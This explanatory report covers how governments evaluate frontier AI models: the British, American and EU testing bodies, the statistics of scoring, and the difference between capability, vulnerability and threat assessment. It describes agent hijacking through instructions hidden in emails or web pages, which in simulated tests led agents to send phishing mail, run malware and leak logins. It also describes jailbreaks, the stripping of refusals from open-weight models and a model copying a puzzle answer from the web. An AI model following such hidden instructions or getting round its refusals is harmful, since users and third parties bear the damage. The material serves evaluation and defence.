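# What governments need in order to evaluate the capabilities of frontier AI models

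## What does it mean for a government to evaluate a frontier AI model?

Evaluating an AI model means running it on tasks and recording what it can do. Governments mainly test tasks that bear on national security, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon, and they try to do so before the developer releases the model. Britain opened the first public body for this purpose in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same month. The European Union followed in 2024 with an office whose requests have legal force, unlike those of the British and American bodies.

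A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. For example, the same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a question about chemistry.

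Where the frontier begins is a matter of choice. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, defines it by capability alone. The report sets no threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it, because the boundary moves as the technology does. Its definition also includes specialised models and systems built on top of models. Regulators need a firmer definition because companies have to know whether a duty applies to them. The EU AI Act therefore presumes that a model belongs in its strictest class of general-purpose models if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps of a computer.

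A capability evaluation tests what a model can do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone intends to use it that way. The conditions include the tools the model has, how many attempts it gets and how much computing power it may use. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh use the broader term "safety evaluation", which also covers a system's weaknesses and its likely effects on the world. Many capability evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that evaluators can compare models. Others are one-off exercises in which experts work with the model for days.

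Safeguards are measures that limit what users can get from a model, such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and account monitoring. They complicate testing because a refusal is weak evidence of inability. A model that declines to explain how to grow a pathogen may still explain it to a user who finds a way around the refusal. Evaluators would therefore rather have safeguards off when measuring what a model can do, but they need them on to learn what the public can get from it. Test results can change what a company does. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

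### One test, from task to report

Booking a flight is a harmless task that has all the parts of a serious test. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist about to join the University of California, Berkeley, used this example in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The numbers below are invented.

An evaluator writes 50 booking requests, each with a route, a date and a price limit, and builds a copy of an airline's website so that no real money is spent. To let the model click and type, the evaluator connects it to a browser through a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A model that works through many steps like this with little human help is called an agent. Each request earns one point if the right ticket is in the airline's database at the end, and zero otherwise.

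Suppose the agent earns 35 out of 50 points, a score of 70%. The 50 requests are only a sample of all the requests the evaluator might have written. The usual formula gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 50} \approx 0.065$, so the agent's success rate on requests of this kind plausibly lies between about 57% and 83%. Another model with 38 points would not be clearly better.

Kapoor objects that older methods look only at the final check, whether the flight was correctly booked, and so miss serious mistakes along the way. Someone who reads the logs might find that in five of the 35 successes, the agent first bought a wrong ticket and paid a fee to cancel it. If the evaluator counts those runs as failures, the score drops to 60%, even though the agent's behaviour is the same.

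The test report should give the model version, the tools, the number of attempts, the state of the safeguards, the scoring rule and the uncertainty in the results. It should also explain what the results mean for decision-makers, for example that the agent books simple flights successfully most of the time but would cost some customers money if nobody watched it. According to the Associated Press, there is no standard procedure for testing how safely an agent acts, even on a task this ordinary.

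A security test has the same structure. The evaluator replaces the airline's website with a copy of a company's network, and the ticket with a file that only an intruder could read. The cyber team at CAISI, the US testing centre (officially CAISSI since autumn 2026), does this general kind of work. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists the team's subjects as finding vulnerabilities, writing code that exploits them and automating cyber operations.

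Some of the resulting reports are public. According to NIST, CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It later assessed another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download, so CAISI did not need the developers' permission to test them. By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.

### Why officials test models themselves

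By the time an official first hears of a new model, its developer has spent months training and testing it. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for policymakers an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they leave society exposed. Testing models before release cannot remove the dilemma, but it provides some evidence before any harm occurs.

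*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues more generally that oversight depends on overseers being able to independently evaluate what they oversee. It contrasts frontier models with COMPAS, a statistical tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is opaque because its maker keeps the method secret, so a court order to disclose it would let any competent statistician check it. Disclosing a frontier model's internals would help much less, because nobody can simply read its behaviour off from them. Rost was the only person who rated the institutions in the study, and he offers his comparisons as hypotheses. The premise that oversight requires independent evaluation needs less defence than the ratings, since officials who cannot run a test, or at least check one, have to take the developer's word.

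A company that evaluates its own model has an interest in the result. If it finds a dangerous capability, it may have to delay a release or add safeguards that annoy paying customers. The Associated Press draws a comparison with cars, where the US government deals with this conflict by crash-testing vehicles itself, publishing the data and setting standards. AI companies have largely policed themselves, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have recently promoted independent evaluation firms as a check.

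Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asks what role is left for government testers if companies hire outside evaluators anyway. One answer is that a company can limit what a hired firm sees or stop using it, whereas a public body reports to a government. This is a good answer only where the public body's access to models is secure. In Britain and the United States, that access also depends on the companies' consent, so public testers there differ less from hired ones than they appear to.

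Another reason for governments to evaluate models themselves is that some tests require classified knowledge. To judge whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work, a tester has to know the steps at which people usually fail, and states classify much of that knowledge. A company may have nobody with the clearance to write the question or mark the answer. A minister told the UK Parliament that Britain's institute works with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the national security community. CAISI, however, leads unclassified evaluations and coordinates with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Classified knowledge can therefore enter its work only through those agencies.

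### The public testing bodies and their powers

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month it hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* calls it the first publicly backed institute of its kind. The founding announcement, which SC Magazine UK quotes, promised to test new types of AI "so that we understand what each new model is capable of". On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

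The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it is not a regulator. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill. In September 2026 news organisations reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. The following month the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he added that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how permanent any such access is.

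The government's plans that autumn did not change the legal position. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans included no new regulatory power and no obligation on AI developers.

UK AISI can advise the government, and its advice reaches the prime minister. On 30 November 2026 its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, published a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham cited the letter before a parliamentary committee the same day and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. His language towards the companies was softer. He asked them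 to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

The American body has had three names in three years. The Biden administration created it within NIST as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* interprets as a pivot away from "safety". On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence"; Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the text. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), presumably because of that order.

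CAISI cannot compel developers either. According to NIST, its mandate is to make voluntary agreements with them and to concentrate on demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The mandate also includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, even though CAISI's findings might one day support such regulation.

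The centre's place in government is also unsettled. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* notes that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has called for a law making the centre a permanent unit of NIST. The centre had three heads between April and July 2026. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the last, NIST's director Arvind Raman, became head on an acting basis. In November there was still no permanent successor. The centre formally reports to Raman as NIST's director, but two former officials told Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked for informal reports as well. Critics fear that this will let politics or the industry's wishes soften the findings, while others expect it to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

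The EU AI Office is a regulator within the European Commission, which set it up in 2024. It supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, which lets the Commission demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine a company that does not comply. Its British and American counterparts also test models, but they can only ask companies to cooperate.

Other countries have copied the British model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten, including France and Japan, and say Britain often helped set them up. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of governments agreed to link their institutes in an international network. It began as a network of "AI Safety Institutes" and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The British and American institutes have also dropped "safety" from their names. The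 network publishes shared measurement practices and its members sometimes run joint tests, but it has no authority over developers.

### What capacity consists of

A country can have an institute and still be unable to test much. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical safety and evaluation. They warn against reading the results as a ranking, and a survey of public records would miss classified work. The pattern is still plausible, because a government can announce an institute quickly but needs years to staff it with qualified people.

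The capacity to evaluate has four parts:

- Skills determine whether the tests measure what they should, and whether anyone can tell a model that failed from a test that failed.
- Staff and money determine how many models a body can examine, how thoroughly, and whether it finishes before the release date.
- Access determines which version of a model the testers see, how early, and how far inside it they can look.
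- Standing in government determines whether a body can obtain secret knowledge, publish an unwelcome result and get someone with power to act on it.

A government can be strong in one of these and weak in another. AFP reported in October 2026 that Britain has promised its institute another £120 million, but the models it most wants to test belong to foreign companies. Most of those companies are in the United States, but the US centre's annual allocation is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget.

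## How does measuring a model's capabilities differ from assessing vulnerabilities and threats?

Governments have long employed people to look for weaknesses in computer systems and others to study hostile states and criminal groups. Both are useful in testing AI models, but their jobs differ from a capability evaluator's. A vulnerability assessment is a search for weaknesses in a given system that an attacker could exploit. A threat assessment is a judgement of who might attack, and with what intent, means and opportunity.

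| | Capability evaluation | Vulnerability assessment | Threat assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | What can this model do under stated conditions, and how well? | Where could an attacker break this system? | Who might attack, how, and how likely is it? |
| Object studied | A model with its tools and computing budget | A system, including its safeguards and the procedures around it | People and organisations, such as states, gangs and insiders |
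| Method | Scored tasks, repeated runs, comparison with other models or with people | Attacks on the system, review of its code and controls | Weighing of intelligence, past incidents and other evidence |
| Training | Machine learning, statistics, the subject under test | Security engineering, penetration testing | Intelligence analysis, knowledge of the adversary |
| Form of the result | An estimated level with a margin of error | A list of flaws, ideally each with a demonstration | A written judgement with a stated probability |
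| What counts as an error | A score above or below the model's real ability | A missed flaw, or a reported flaw that nobody could exploit | A wrong view of an adversary's intent or means, or too much certainty |

### Definitions from security and intelligence work

Much of the vocabulary comes from NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which covers the computer systems of US federal agencies. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit. A threat is any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system, for example by unauthorised access or the destruction of data. Impact is the size of the harm. Likelihood combines the chance that someone starts an attack with the chance that the attack, once started, does damage. Risk is a function of likelihood and impact.

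For hostile threats, the guide bases likelihood on the adversary's intent, capability and targeting. "Capability" here means what the adversary can do, including their skills and tools. An AI model might be one of those tools, so an evaluation of the model's capabilities can provide evidence for a threat assessment but is not one itself.

The guide does not fit AI models perfectly. It counts human error, equipment failure and natural disasters as sources of threat, as well as adversaries, but only if the harm comes through an information system. That covers someone hacking into a power company but not someone following a model's advice to grow a pathogen.

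US intelligence agencies have separate rules for judgements about adversaries. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, sets out these rules in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Intelligence Community Directive 203. Analysts must be objective, timely and independent of political considerations, and they must use all available sources. They must also follow nine tradecraft standards, which include separating evidence from assumptions, considering other explanations and saying when a judgement has changed.

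The directive also gives probability words fixed meanings. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, and "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. An analyst may not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because confidence describes the basis for the judgement and likelihood describes the event.

These rules followed an error in a US intelligence estimate. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction used terms of confidence without explaining them, and the invading forces later found no such weapons. According to the National Intelligence University (NIU), that estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress in 2004 to require reviews of analytic tradecraft. The first version of the directive followed in 2007.

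A 70% score on a capability test is a measured success rate. If an agent books 35 of 50 flights correctly, another laboratory can repeat the test and compare results. A threat analyst who puts the chance of an attack next year at 70%, by contrast, is stating a degree of belief about a single event that nobody can rerun.

### Finding one flaw and measuring a level

One working attack proves that a system has a flaw. CAISI described a competition, held with UK AISI, in which more than 400 people tried to hijack AI agents. An attacker hijacks an agent by hiding instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, so that it does the attacker's work instead of the user's. The participants made over 250,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded at least once against each.

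One success can also prove that a model has some ability. But an official deciding whether a release is safe usually wants to know that the model cannot do something, such as take over a hospital's network. Failed attempts cannot fully prove this. If a model fails all $n$ independent attempts, the usual 95% upper limit on its success rate is about $3/n$, which is still 6% after 50 failures.

A rare success can matter a lot to an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of attempts on average. An evaluator who makes 50 attempts has about a 61% chance of seeing no success ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$). An attacker who makes 500 attempts has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once ($1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993$).

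The 6% limit also holds only for the prompts, tools and computing budget that the evaluator used. To claim that the model can do no more, the evaluator has to argue that nobody else would get much more out of it. Evaluators therefore put a lot of work into elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. Small choices affect the result. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), scores on the mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without a prompt that the developer recommended.

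Security testers have the same difficulty if someone asks them to certify that a system has no flaws. CAISI concluded from its own hijacking tests that red teaming, which means attacking a system to test it, can reveal other weaknesses even after new systems address the known attacks. But an incomplete search is still useful. If testers find five flaws and miss 15, the system's owner can still fix the five. By contrast, a capability estimate far below the true level may be worse than no estimate, because an official may rely on it to approve a release.

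Capability estimates can also be too high. CAISI found that GPT-5 had taken the answer to a security puzzle from a solution posted online. An evaluator who counted that as a success would have credited the model with hacking skill it had not demonstrated.

A threat assessment of this kind needs an adversary, but a capability can matter without one. An agent that can rewrite a company's database can destroy records by mistake. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help maintainers repair them. In each case, the evaluator measures the same ability whether or not there is an adversary.

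### One model, three assessments

GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model mentioned earlier, shows how the three kinds of work relate to each other. Its developer, Z.ai, released it in June 2026, and CAISI published an assessment of it in July.

CAISI first measured how well GLM-5.2 could attack software. One of its tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model being tested receives the faulty code and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The test does not measure whether a model can find a flaw by itself. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points, compared with 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. For a broader measure, CAISI used 285 difficult "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver has to break into a program to reach a hidden piece of text.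 GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of them and GPT-5.5 solved 70.5%. Overall, CAISI placed GLM-5.2's cyber ability near that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

CAISI made these measurements on versions of the American models without their usual external filters. The refusals trained into the models stayed in place, so even these scores may fall somewhat short of what the models could do.

To assess the safeguards, CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with their filters on. It gave GLM-5.2 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an openly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. It refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which asked for working attacks without stating a bad purpose, so a user could get help by leaving the purpose out. Because GLM-5.2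 is open-weight, users can also remove its refusals altogether, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

CAISI's report does not assess which groups are likely to use GLM-5.2. An analyst assessing this might start with a hypothetical gang that extorts money from hospitals. It clearly intends to attack hospitals and has done so before. It is good at tricking staff into giving up passwords but cannot write browser exploits. The analyst would ask whether GLM-5.2 would enable it to write them, and whether the gang already has something better.

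Suppose the analyst estimates a 30% chance that the gang will try a browser exploit in the coming year, and a 20% chance that such an attempt would harm a hospital. NIST prescribes no formula for combining the two, but the simplest approach is to multiply them, which gives 6%. Under Directive 203, the analyst would call this "very unlikely". If a stronger model doubled the gang's chance of success, the probability of harm would double to 12%, but the analyst would still call it "very unlikely".

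The gang could also change its plans. NIST calls it "threat shifting" when adversaries respond to defences, for example by waiting or by choosing a less protected target. If hospitals updated their browsers faster, the gang might go back to stealing passwords. The threat assessment would then be out of date, but GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench would not change.

### Where the work overlaps

Red teaming tests a model's safeguards and its abilities together, which can make the results hard to interpret. If a red team asks a model for a working attack and doesn't get one, the safeguards may have held or the model may have been unable to produce one. Even if the model answers, the answer may be worthless.

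CAISI deals with part of this problem by scoring whether a model complies separately from how much relevant detail it gives. With GLM-5.2, the most effective jailbreak for malicious cyber requests tended to reduce the detail in the answers, so counting only compliance would have overstated what an attacker gained. CAISI's biology test scores compliance and detail but not accuracy, so it can show that a model will discuss a dangerous procedure, but not whether the procedure would work.

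A single exercise can still give evidence about both capabilities and vulnerabilities. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached 17 of 32 steps on an attack path, compared with 28.5 for the top American models. The testers also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it, which is a finding about a vulnerability rather than a capability.

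Threat assessments help evaluators decide which abilities to test. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), written at Pattern Labs, a company that designs security tests for AI models, describes one method. The evaluator first asks what decision the test should inform, then who might cause harm and how. The evaluator then works out which abilities would make a critical difference to that attacker and sets a level at which each becomes dangerous. The paper presents the method as practitioners' advice that still needs experimental validation.

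In one example, an official must decide whether to allow an AI system's release and worries about software developers who work inside critical infrastructure, such as a power company. These insiders can already program and know the network, so the official learns little from testing a model's general programming or its ability to research the target from outside. The important ability is moving between machines inside the network while still running malicious code. One possible threshold is doing this with a high probability of evading standard security software. If the official worried about foreign hackers instead, the ability to research the target from outside might well be worth testing.

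Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold when they design the test, so that they do not argue over it once the results are in. This is sensible, but it makes the test depend on the threat assessment. If the official has the wrong attacker in mind, the evaluators may accurately measure an ability that hardly matters.

Cyber tests also need people who know how to attack systems. Gekker and colleagues point out that in a test of whether a model can discover a new flaw, the model may have memorized the solution if the flaw was in its training data. If the flaw is public and the model has internet access, it may look the solution up. Cutting off the internet prevents this but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers can go online. Evaluators can instead use an unpublished flaw, but then they need someone who can find one or plant one convincingly. The same specialist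 can read the model's failed attempts and tell whether it was close to succeeding.

### CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek

CAISI has published two evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For the first, released in September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. For the second, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in April 2026. The table sorts the main findings by type.

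| Type of finding | 2025 evaluation | 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The best US model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model | About 8 months behind the US frontier; 32% on hard security puzzles, against 71% for GPT-5.5 |
| Vulnerability to hijacking | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's instructions than US frontier models | No test reported |
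| Vulnerability to jailbreaking | DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for US models | No test reported |
| Political content | Four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as US models | No test reported |
| Cost | One US model cost 35% less on average for similar performance | Cheaper than a comparable US model on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
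| Adoption | Downloads up nearly 1,000% since January 2025 | Not reported |

CAISI estimated V4's level of capability by treating models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the model's chance of success is $\sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j)$, where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. On the scale CAISI used for its results, a model that scores 200 points higher has three times the odds of solving a given task. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each with a margin of 28 points, so GPT-5.5 had about 12 times V4's odds. On a task that V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

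DeepSeek's own tests put V4 roughly level with American models that were two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI's estimate is more credible because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were not public. The 32% figure for the security puzzles is weaker evidence, because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the puzzles.

The 2025 vulnerability findings cover two kinds of attack that harm different people. Hijacking harms the person using the agent. In CAISI's simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. Jailbreaking mostly harms other people, because the user is the one seeking forbidden help. A company choosing a model for its office assistant would care more about the hijacking figure, and a police force would care more about the jailbreaking figure.

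CAISI's press release leaves out the underlying rates, so "12 times more likely" is hard to interpret. It could mean 1% against 12%, or 8% against 96%. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives the full study's rates for one kind of attack, the theft of login codes, as 37% for DeepSeek and 4% for the American models.

None of the findings in the table is a threat assessment. The download figures suggest how many people might be exposed to DeepSeek's weaknesses, and the political findings could be evidence in a study of foreign influence. But a count of misleading statements does not show who intended them or whether anyone believed them.

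Politicians nevertheless drew conclusions about threats from the 2025 report. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in CAISI's press release that DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The capability results do not support this, because solving fewer tasks does not make a model more dangerous. The hijacking results give it some support, at least for people who use DeepSeek's models as agents. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, who hoped the report would win votes for banning DeepSeek from government devices. The hijacking results are again the most relevant, because an official's agent might read emails from strangers. The 2026 evaluation does not show whether V4 fixed the problem.

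Directive 203 forbids intelligence analysts from shaping an assessment to support a policy. It applies only to the intelligence agencies, so it did not cover CAISI's report or the minister's comments on it.

### Is the distinction only bureaucratic?

A sceptic could argue that distinguishing capabilities from vulnerabilities and threats matters mainly for organising the work. CAISI tests capabilities, hijacking and safeguards in the same centre, and it put the results for GLM-5.2 in one report. A minister wants to know whether a model is dangerous, which depends on its abilities, its weaknesses and its likely users together. NIST's own guide combines threats and vulnerabilities into a single judgement of risk. Strict separation could even do harm if each team assumed that another was assessing how these factors combine.

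One organisation can measure capabilities, assess vulnerabilities and assess threats, but merging the results loses information. A single danger score that added points for ability and for weakness could give the same total to a strong model with good defences and a weak model with poor ones. In 2025 DeepSeek's models were less capable than the American ones and also easier to hijack. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, yet it appeared harder to hijack than the other open-weight models CAISI tested.

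Capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats also require different remedies. A developer can fix a vulnerability, such as a flaw in a filter, sometimes within days, but cannot remove a capability from a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Police can reduce a threat by arresting a gang, without changing the model or its safeguards. A minister who hears only that the risk is "high" does not know which remedy to ask for.

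The two kinds of test also need different safeguard settings, off for measuring capabilities and on for assessing vulnerabilities. One team can do both on the same computers, but it has to ask the developer for two versions of the model and run each separately.

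## What skills does it take to find out what a model can do?

Few people have all the skills a serious capability evaluation requires, so it takes a team. NIST lists software engineers, AI researchers, specialists in cyber and biological security, and measurement scientists among the people at CAISI. The table lists the jobs roughly in the order a team needs them. One person may do several jobs, and somebody has to think about containment from the start.

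| Step | Who does it | Typical mistake without them |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the ability to test | Threat analyst, subject expert | The team tests something attackers can already do |
| Writing and scoring tasks | Subject expert, measurement scientist | The scoring rule rejects good answers or accepts useless ones |
| Building the harness | Software engineer | A broken tool looks like a weakness of the model |
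| Elicitation | Machine-learning researcher | The score falls far below what a skilled user would get |
| Running the tests | Infrastructure engineer | A computing limit stops the model halfway |
| Reading transcripts | Subject expert, machine-learning researcher | Cheating counts as success |
| Reporting | Statistician, adviser who knows the officials | "We did not see it" turns into "it cannot do it" |
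| Containment | Security engineer | The agent acts on real systems |

### Choosing the ability and writing the tasks

An evaluator who starts from a likely attacker still has to decide which abilities to test. Gekker and colleagues recommend three kinds: those whose absence currently holds attackers back, those that make up the hardest part of the work, and those that let attackers operate on a much larger scale. For example, a fraud gang that already writes convincing letters would gain little from a model that writes slightly better ones, but a great deal from one that can hold ten thousand convincing conversations at once. Someone who has investigated fraud will know this, but a machine-learning researcher may not.

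The team then sets the level at which the ability becomes dangerous. Gekker and colleagues accept a test score, a number of flaws found from a known list, or even a description such as "high-school level", as long as an expert can tell when a model has reached it. The team can choose the level by asking what attackers can already do without the model. The tests should also cover the range just below the dangerous level, so that officials can see a model getting closer.

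Different abilities call for different kinds of test. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes running automated tests first, then using the results to decide where human experts should spend their time working directly with the model. For some subjects, the institute also planned uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with existing tools such as internet search. These studies need skills closer to those of a clinical trial, such as recruiting participants and running a control group.

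Even a question-and-answer test needs subject experts. A computer can mark multiple-choice answers, but open-ended questions reveal much more about what a model knows. UK AISI's *Early insights from developing question answer evaluations for frontier AI* explains that open-ended questions are hard to write and to grade automatically, because many different answers may be valid. If the question is why a laboratory procedure failed, only someone who has done the procedure can say which explanations are plausible. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic wants measurement specialists and subject experts to design tests together, and developers to check AI graders against human experts. The company also warns that small choices, such as the order of the answer options, can change the results.

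### Why abilities can seem to appear suddenly

Testing just below the dangerous level is of little use if abilities appear without warning, and for a time many researchers thought they did. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it couldn't be predicted by extending the trend from the smaller models. One example was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero even as their size and training grew many times over, but the version with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, did far better than chance.

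Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule may create the jump. The arithmetic test gave credit only when the whole answer was right. When they gave models of the GPT-3 family similar sums and measured how far each answer was from the correct one, performance improved smoothly with size. On a large collection of benchmarks, more than 92% of the emergent abilities they counted appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by scoring the models harshly.

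A ten-step cyberattack, like a sum with several digits, succeeds only if every part is right. If a model completes each step with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, it completes the whole attack with probability $p^{10}$. That is about 11% when $p$ is 0.80, 35% when it is 0.90, and 60% when it is 0.95. An improvement of 15 percentage points on each step therefore makes the model more than five times as likely to complete the attack.

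So the critics were right that a score can jump suddenly without a sudden change in the model. This makes jumps easier to foresee, but not harmless. If an attack on a hospital takes ten steps, it does its damage only when all ten succeed, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters for the hospital.

An evaluator should therefore track both the whole task and the separate steps across successive models. An average over the steps is not enough. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and a model completes nine of them 99% of the time but the tenth only 10% of the time. Its average is about 90%. If every step succeeded at that rate, the model would have a 35% chance of completing the attack, but its real chance is about 9%. If the next model can do the tenth step as well as the others, the chance rises to about 90%. Only somebody who has tracked that step will anticipate the jump, which is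 another reason to have people on the team who know how attacks work.

Evaluators now do much of this routinely. The British and American testers reported how many steps of an attack path Kimi K3 had reached, and NIST says one of CAISI's teams is designing ways to measure agents' partial progress on hard tasks. The AI Security Institute also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete alone. In its narrow set of tasks, that length has been doubling every few months, and recent models have exceeded the earlier trend.

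Changes in how much computing power an agent may use during a test can also create a false jump or hide a real one. This is a newer problem, which the institute's work has revealed. Most tests cap that computing power. When the institute raised the caps, the agents' measured ability changed, as did the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and how fast frontier models appeared to be improving. If one year's test has a much larger cap than the last, the larger cap may account for part of the apparent progress.

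### The harness and elicitation

The software around a model, called the harness, can change the chance of success at each step even when the model stays the same. Suppose the harness lets an agent notice when a step has failed and try once more. If the two attempts are independent, an 80% chance of success per step becomes 96%, and the chance of completing the ten-step attack rises from 11% to 66%.

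Real differences can be just as large. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small game-like worlds whose rules the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) attributes the lower score to the foundation's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models. The higher score came from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing how much of its earlier work the model keeps in view.

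The right score depends on the purpose. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, which makes sense for a ranking. For an official who wants to know what people could do with Astra, 99.9% is the better figure, because customers can use OpenAI's features. If this had been a test of a dangerous ability with the danger level set at 80%, the choice of harness would have decided whether the model reached it. An evaluation team therefore needs engineers who can build a harness suited to a particular model, as well as one that suits all models.

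Building a good harness is part of elicitation. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several other techniques:

- writing prompts that encourage the model to plan or to divide up the task
- giving it tools, such as a command line or the internet
- generating many answers and choosing the best
- having several copies of the model criticise each other's work

UK AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training. If that holds for a given task, a model trained with $10^{25}$ operations, the EU's threshold, could perform like one trained with $5 \times 10^{25}$ to $2 \times 10^{26}$. The gain will differ from task to task, so adding a fixed amount to a poorly elicited score won't correct it.

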